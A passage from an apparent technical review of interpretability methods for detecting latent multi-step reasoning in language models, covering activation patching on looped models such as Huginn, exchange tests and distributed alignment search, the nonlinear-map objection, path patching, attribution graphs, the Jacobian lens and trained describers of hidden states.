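h′ = h + P(h_other − h),

where P keeps only the directions that the probes use to identify entities. The two questions started from different entities, but the remaining relations were the same, so the researchers could predict the new answer. After patches at repetitions 1 to 5, the model gave that answer in 79% to 99% of cases.

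A single pass through four layers can also carry the effect across two or three hops. After one more repetition, the next two entities in the chain matched the other question in 81% to 98% of cases. The third matched in 31% to 71%, and the fourth hardly changed.

The controls make it unlikely that the patch merely disrupted the model. From repetition 2 onwards, replacing random directions was 68 to 82 percentage points less effective than the patch. When the other question led to the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. At repetition 1, however, replacing random directions produced the predicted answer 51% of the time. The test covers only one trained model, with a vocabulary of 217 tokens.

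Sesodia and colleagues offer several reasons why similar steps did not show up in Huginn, including the method used to read the hidden states. In their own models, the logit lens followed every hop in only one training run for each number of repetitions, even where probes found the hops in most runs. Lu and colleagues did not train probes.

Another possible reason is that Huginn's training varied the number of repetitions at random, so there was no fixed number to spread the steps across. This can't be the whole explanation, because Massoli and colleagues also found entities in the right order in a model trained with a varying number of repetitions. Huginn also learned from ordinary text, which rarely has one correct intermediate result for each step.

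### Interventions on Huginn

Wang and Reid intervened on Huginn itself, with 16 repetitions. Their main readout, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an earlier state h(v) affects a later state h(t), averaged over many texts:

J = average of ∂h(t)/∂h(v).

The lens multiplies the earlier state by J and then applies the output matrix. On Huginn, it worked only over about two repetitions, so separate lenses were fitted to target different repetitions.

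For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" was the top token by repetitions 2 to 3. Other lenses also ranked it first at repetitions 7, 10 to 11, and 14 to 15. Huginn therefore seems to have the answer to this two-hop question early and keep it for the rest of the run. These readings don't show whether the model identified Japan before Tokyo.

The model could be storing the answer or working it out again in each repetition. To test which, Wang and Reid changed the encoded question that R1 receives in every repetition. When they removed it from repetition 8 onwards, the median rank of the answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to about 40,000. This result alone is ambiguous because removing the question also gives the model an input unlike any in its training.

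A second intervention avoids that problem. Wang and Reid replaced the encoded question with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. Huginn gave the answer to the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when they made the change as late as repetition 12. The old answer faded within about two repetitions, and the new one came close to the top within about four.

Huginn can therefore start a new calculation at repetition 12 and finish it before the repetitions end, so a late repetition doesn't have to perform a late step of the reasoning. This is strong evidence against a single chain that advances one step in each of the 16 repetitions. The model could still take a few ordered steps within the four or so repetitions it needs to produce a new answer.

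Wang and Reid also tried to swap the intermediate concept in two-hop questions. The swap produced the predicted answer in 6% of cases for Huginn, 29% for Ouro-2.6B and 52% for Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. Without any intervention, the models answered 28%, 48% and 63% of the questions correctly. Dividing the swap success rates by these accuracies, as a rough correction, gives about 0.2 for Huginn, 0.6 for Ouro and 0.8 for Qwen, so Huginn's low accuracy explains only part of the difference. The interventions worked on Huginn only near the end of the repetitions, which may be too late to change a bridge entity that the model has already used.

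Ouro shows some signs of progress from one repetition to the next. It runs 48 layers four times, and its training scored the output after every repetition. For "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens returned words such as "footwear" in the first repetition and "Italy" from the second onward. A question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands also takes two hops, but "Paris" was already the top token at the end of the first repetition.

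## Which methods can follow a step across layers and positions?

Probes, lenses and ordinary patching each start from one layer and one position, so they can miss a step that a model spreads over several layers or positions, or passes along a chain of them. With other methods, researchers first state what the model should compute, or which parts of it should pass a value on, and then test whether changing the network has the effects they would expect if that were true.

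### Exchange tests

An exchange test begins with a small algorithm that the model might be following. For problems of the form (a + b) × c, the algorithm might be to compute s = a + b and then s × c. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a base problem, such as (3 + 4) × 2, and a source problem, such as (1 + 8) × 5. The sums are 7 and 9, and the answers are 14 and 45.
2. Make the exchange in the algorithm. With 9 in place of 7, it returns 9 × 2 = 18.
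3. Make the exchange in the model. Run it on the base problem, but give the part that supposedly holds s the value it has in the source run.
4. Check whether the model answers 18.

An answer of 18 is informative because it is wrong for both problems. Other ideas about what the exchanged part holds predict other answers.

| What the exchanged part holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 14 |
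| a | (1 + 4) × 2 = 10 |
| b | (3 + 8) × 2 = 22 |
| a + b | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| c | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| a × c, which the model adds to b × c | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| The final answer | 45 |

The test can't distinguish a part that holds the sum of a and b from one that holds both numbers but not their sum, because exchanging either part would produce 18. To rule out the second case, a researcher has to show that no smaller piece of the exchanged part produces 10 or 22.

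Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of problems and record the share in which the model gives the predicted answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, calls this share interchange intervention accuracy. The method is based on causal abstraction, a theory that treats both the algorithm and the network as systems of causes and effects. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if exchanges in the network have the same results as the matching exchanges in the algorithm. The swaps of countries in two-hop questions and of intermediate values in CODI each tested a single step in this way.

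The exchanged part doesn't have to be a single site. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network with known weights that takes four numbers. It reports whether the statements x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. Two neurons compare the first pair:

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), n₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The two numbers are equal only if both neurons are 0. Suppose (x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) in the base input and (0, 1) in the source input. The numbers are unequal in both inputs, so replacing the base neuron values with the source values shouldn't change the output. Replacing both neurons changes (n₁, n₂) from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output stays the same. Replacing only n₁ gives (0, 0), which the later layers treat as equality, so the output flips. A researcher who replaced one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude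 that the network doesn't follow the algorithm.

A hypothesis about the Imagine question could likewise assign John Lennon to the states at "Imagine" and "is" together. But the researcher has to propose this assignment before testing it.

Researchers can check the method on networks whose steps are known. They can write the weights by hand, as in this example, or train a network until it passes exchange tests for a chosen algorithm, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

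### Learning which directions to exchange

A single layer may also mix several values in the same numbers. Suppose a model stores the sum s and the multiplier c as

h = (s + c, s − c).

The base problem above then has the state (9, 5), and the source problem has (14, 4). Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (14, 5), which corresponds to a sum of 9.5 and a multiplier of 4.5, so the model answers neither problem sensibly. But if the researcher rotates the state by 45 degrees, one axis holds s and the other holds c. Replacing only the base's s value with the source's and rotating back gives (11, 7), which corresponds to a sum of 9 and a multiplier of 2, and the model answers 18.

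*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a way to learn this rotation, called distributed alignment search. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure, it rotates the base and source states, swaps the chosen coordinates and rotates back:

h′ = R⁻¹ · (first k coordinates of R·h_source, remaining coordinates of R·h_base).

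Training adjusts the rotation R so that the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures exchange accuracy on new pairs.

The search can find a value that no single neuron holds. It has also allowed researchers to test finer steps, such as the carry in addition, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) exchanges. In 27 + 45, for example, removing the carry should change the answer from 72 to 62. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses learned subspaces to study how Llama calculates with cyclic concepts.

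But the researcher still has to choose the layer, the position and the number of coordinates, and train a new rotation for each choice. Each point in a plot of exchange accuracy by layer therefore comes from a separate search. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each value.

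### The nonlinear-map objection

A rotation can only find values that lie along straight directions, and some values don't, such as digits, which lie around a circle in Gemma. A more flexible map could replace the rotation, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, almost any algorithm fits any network.

For instance, suppose that in the arithmetic example a layer holds 3, 4 and 2 separately and the model never computes 7. A flexible map can add 3 and 4 itself and output the sum as a coordinate. When the researcher replaces 7 with 9, the inverse of the map can produce a state that makes the model answer 18. The exchange test then succeeds even though the map did the addition. A probe can also compute the sum itself, but the map can additionally construct a state that leads the model to the right answer.

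The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, that for every possible answer each layer has some state that produces it, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues found that the problem arises in practice even when the network can't solve the task. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks one of them. With a nonlinear map, exchange accuracy was perfect even for Pythia models with random weights. It was also high for trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

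The choice of map also affects where a step seems to take place. In a three-layer network trained on a version of the equality task, rotations found the results of the comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third. With a nonlinear map, exchange accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the drop with rotations does not by itself show that the network had finished with those results by the third layer.

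One reply to the objection is that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, exchange accuracy was low. Their maps did transfer to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split into training and test sentences isn't strict enough, and testing on new values is essential.

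Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, exchange accuracy with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while accuracy with an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start. This makes the linear result look more meaningful, but Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring linear maps. Exchange accuracy with linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can learn part of the task too.

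Geiger and colleagues connect the problem to an old argument in philosophy that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, nearly every object implements nearly every computation. They argue that mappings are best judged by how well they generalise and predict. By that standard, the claim that a model computes a + b is supported when it correctly predicts the results of interventions that were not used to find the mapping.

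Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove every false positive, however. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a rule under which a man next to the counter "is" and a woman next to the counter "are". No competent model of English follows it, but an exchange test can seem to find it. Suppose that the first number of a hidden state is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. Only the second number affects the verb. The states for "man" and "woman" are then

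(−2, −1) and (2, −1).

They differ by (4, 0). Exchanging only the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 adds half of that difference to each number, so the state for "man" becomes

(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1 and the model writes "are". The exchange has made the verb plural because of a difference in gender. This resembles the earlier case of a dormant direction, but here the model always uses the second direction, so a check for dormant directions wouldn't detect the error.

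Ordinary behaviour exposes the problem in this example, because the model writes "is" after both subjects. In arithmetic, there may be no such warning. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that models have directions that add a constant to the result of a calculation, and that searches with linear maps found parasite features in two-digit addition. In the problem (3 + 4) × 2, such a feature could link an unused record of the sum to a direction that raises the answer by 4. Replacing 7 with 9 would then produce the expected answer, 18, for the wrong reason. Changing the multiplier to 5 would reveal this, because the same replacement should then raise the answer by 10, but the feature would still raise it by 4.

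### Changing several sites or one connection

Exchange tests need a proposed algorithm. Without one, researchers can still patch several parts of a model together and look for effects that no single part produces. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 short arithmetic word problems.

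They ran the model on each problem twice, once with a prompt that led it to write out its reasoning and once with one that led it to answer directly. They took the output of each attention head at each token of the written reasoning and inserted it into the direct run, just after the words "The answer is". They tested each combination of token and head in a separate run. Because results for individual tokens were noisy, they grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns and numbers.

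Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. Patching the three best heads for each part of speech all at once moved the model's next-token probabilities much closer to those of the run with written reasoning and recovered part of the right answer's lead over its nearest competitor. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not help. Since a different problem can't supply the right numbers, some of the effect probably comes from information about the task or format, such as the fact that a number should come next.

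Dura and colleagues also switched off the heads they had found. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 32, calculated from their percentages.

| Heads switched off | With written reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 |
| Chosen by patching | 0 | 4 |
| Chosen by their response to random activations | 4 | 2 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 |

The selected heads clearly matter when the model writes out its reasoning. But heads that react strongly to random activations matter almost as much, so the method may partly be finding the model's most fragile components. For direct answers, where any intermediate steps would have to be latent, intervening on the selected heads made the model fail only one more problem than intervening on randomly chosen heads. Dura and colleagues acknowledge that the selected heads also support other functions, such as separating the prompt's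 example from the question.

Their selection method also misses heads that have an effect only when combined, because it ranks heads by their individual effects and then combines the best ones.

There are too many combinations of attention heads to solve this by testing them all from the start. The model has 336 heads, and patching them one at a time took about 30 seconds for each token of the written reasoning. At the same speed, testing every pair would take about 83 minutes per token, and testing every group of three would take more than six days.

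Path patching tests a connection between two parts instead of the parts themselves. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, places it in the same family as activation patching and causal tracing. It relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Suppose the feed-forward block in layer 8 adds John Lennon at "Imagine", and attention in layer 14 carries him to the last position. Let x be the input that layer 14 receives at "Imagine", o the contribution of the layer 8 block, and o′ its contribution when the prompt names another song. The experimenter gives layer 14 the input

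x′ = x − o + o′

and leaves the input to every other block unchanged until layer 14 has run. If the answer shifts to the spouse of the other performer, layer 14 was using what layer 8 wrote. Ordinary patching of the layer 8 block couldn't establish this, because the change would also reach every other later block.

The test covers only the direct connection. If layer 10 converts the output of layer 8 into the form that layer 14 uses, the experimenter has to test the chain from 8 to 10 to 14. If two connections carry the same information, changing one may have no effect. In a 32-layer model with two positions where Lennon could be represented, there are 1,488 possible connections between sites, 19,840 chains of three sites and 179,800 chains of four. Researchers therefore usually need other evidence to choose which ones to test.

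### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs estimate many connections at once. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a replacement for the feed-forward blocks. It consists of features, units that each respond to a narrow range of inputs and ideally stand for one concept.
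2. Run the prompt and hold the attention weights at the values they have in the original model. Add an error term wherever the features don't reproduce the original computation.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With the attention weights fixed, this is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by a constant.
4. Remove weak connections, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

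The resulting graph led from Dallas to a group of features for Texas, which led to Austin together with features for naming a capital. A weaker connection went directly from Dallas to Austin. A single prompt can therefore involve both the stepwise route and the direct association that *Layer-Order Inversion* describes, and a graph can show both.

The graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers checked it in the original model. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, taken from another prompt, and Claude answered "Sacramento". When they substituted features for other states and countries, Claude named the capitals of those places. These are exchange tests in which the researchers used the graph to form the hypothesis and choose the features to exchange.

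The graph doesn't show how the model chose where to attend. For example, it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why attention selected "Dallas" over the other words. This is a serious gap when the model must pick the next link from many facts in the prompt, because choosing the right fact is most of the step. The graph also contains error terms, and a path that runs into one can't be interpreted. A longer chain has more chances to run into one.

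The Dallas case is good evidence that Claude used an intermediate result for that question, but it isn't representative of how often the method finds one. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The Jacobian lens and intermediate results

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid applied to Huginn. The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that some representations in Claude play a similar role, and that these often include intermediate results.

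Their version of the lens measures effects on the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones. This gives every word in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. A concept can therefore rank highly even when the model isn't about to name it. They found that the tuned lens, by contrast, tended to skip ahead to the answer.

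For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states, and Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. If the two directions are at right angles, a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" has 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap, and everything else stays the same.

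They made this change at every token position and over a range of layers, so they didn't need to know where the model keeps the intermediate result. The change also reaches all the copies that use the same direction. Because it covers many places at once, a successful swap alone doesn't show where the step happens.

On 50 two-hop questions, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Such swaps rarely worked in Wang and Reid's tests on Huginn, so the method works better on some model designs than on others.

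The direction for "spider" might already contain part of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing the intermediate result. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues limited the swaps to different ranges of layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only by changing the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. This is good evidence that Claude uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer, at least on the questions where the swaps succeeded.

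They also followed two intermediate results in one arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, the values 21, 42 and 49 began to rise in rank together but reached the top in the order of the calculation: 21 at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching had effects at the same depths. Most of the visible calculation took place in the last third of the network. Gupta and colleagues had similarly found that even single facts emerge late in smaller models.

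Another experiment compared the lens with a probe. For each intermediate concept, the researchers computed a probe direction by averaging the hidden states from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split this direction into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part in 90 two-hop questions.

| What they swapped | Predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
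| The lens directions for the two concepts | 60 |
| The part of the probe direction made of lens directions | 61 |
| The remainder of the probe direction | 28 |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens directions held at their original values | 6 |

The part made of lens directions typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe direction's variance, so most of what a probe reads may have little direct effect on the answer, even when the probe identifies the right concept.

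The lens can also show a concept that the model isn't using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude four kinds of task on passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the readings about equally often in all four. Replacing the concept of Spanish with French affected only some of the tasks. Claude named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

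In other cases, the model uses the same value in two tasks, but the lens shows it in only one. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the first letter of the number of characters in a line, the lens did show numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

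Gurnee and colleagues interpret such cases as a difference between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. Their ablation results fit this interpretation. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a wide range of layers lowered accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero, but hardly changed scores on tasks such as judging sentiment. It also harmed performance on school arithmetic less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. But Gurnee and colleagues partly define "automatic" by whether the model can still do a task after these interventions, so the distinction can't be used to predict which steps the lens will show.

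Like the logit lens, the basic Jacobian lens covers only single tokens. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't be certain whether those layers lack usable intermediate results or the lens fails to detect them.

### Models trained to describe hidden states

A trained describer is a language model that answers questions about another model's hidden states. It could in principle describe a step that no single word captures. It resembles a Patchscope, except that the describer is trained to interpret the inserted state.

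The evidence for latent reasoning is still very thin. *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, iter.ca's informal account of unfinished experiments, reports training a describer on the continuous thoughts of a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. The training tasks were to predict how removing a step would affect the answer, predict the final answer early, and reconstruct the prompt from the vectors and the answer.

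The author calls the resulting descriptions "mostly coherent but wrong". For instance, when asked what the model was thinking about, the describer gave "72", which was the final answer. The author suspects this happened because every training task involved the final answer.

The describer may also have calculated the answer itself. In the CODI model described earlier, the vectors held 8 and 16 but not their sum, 24. A describer that received those two values and had learned to report answers could add them and return 24. Its description would correctly predict the output but misstate what the vectors contained.

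Better training data are hard to produce because nobody has a list of correct descriptions for continuous thoughts. Arithmetic problems partly solve this, because researchers can check a describer against their known intermediate results. If researchers replace the vector for 16 with one for 20, the description should change from 16 to 20 and the answer from 24 to 28. A describer that reports only the final answer would fail this test, because its description would change from 24 to 28.
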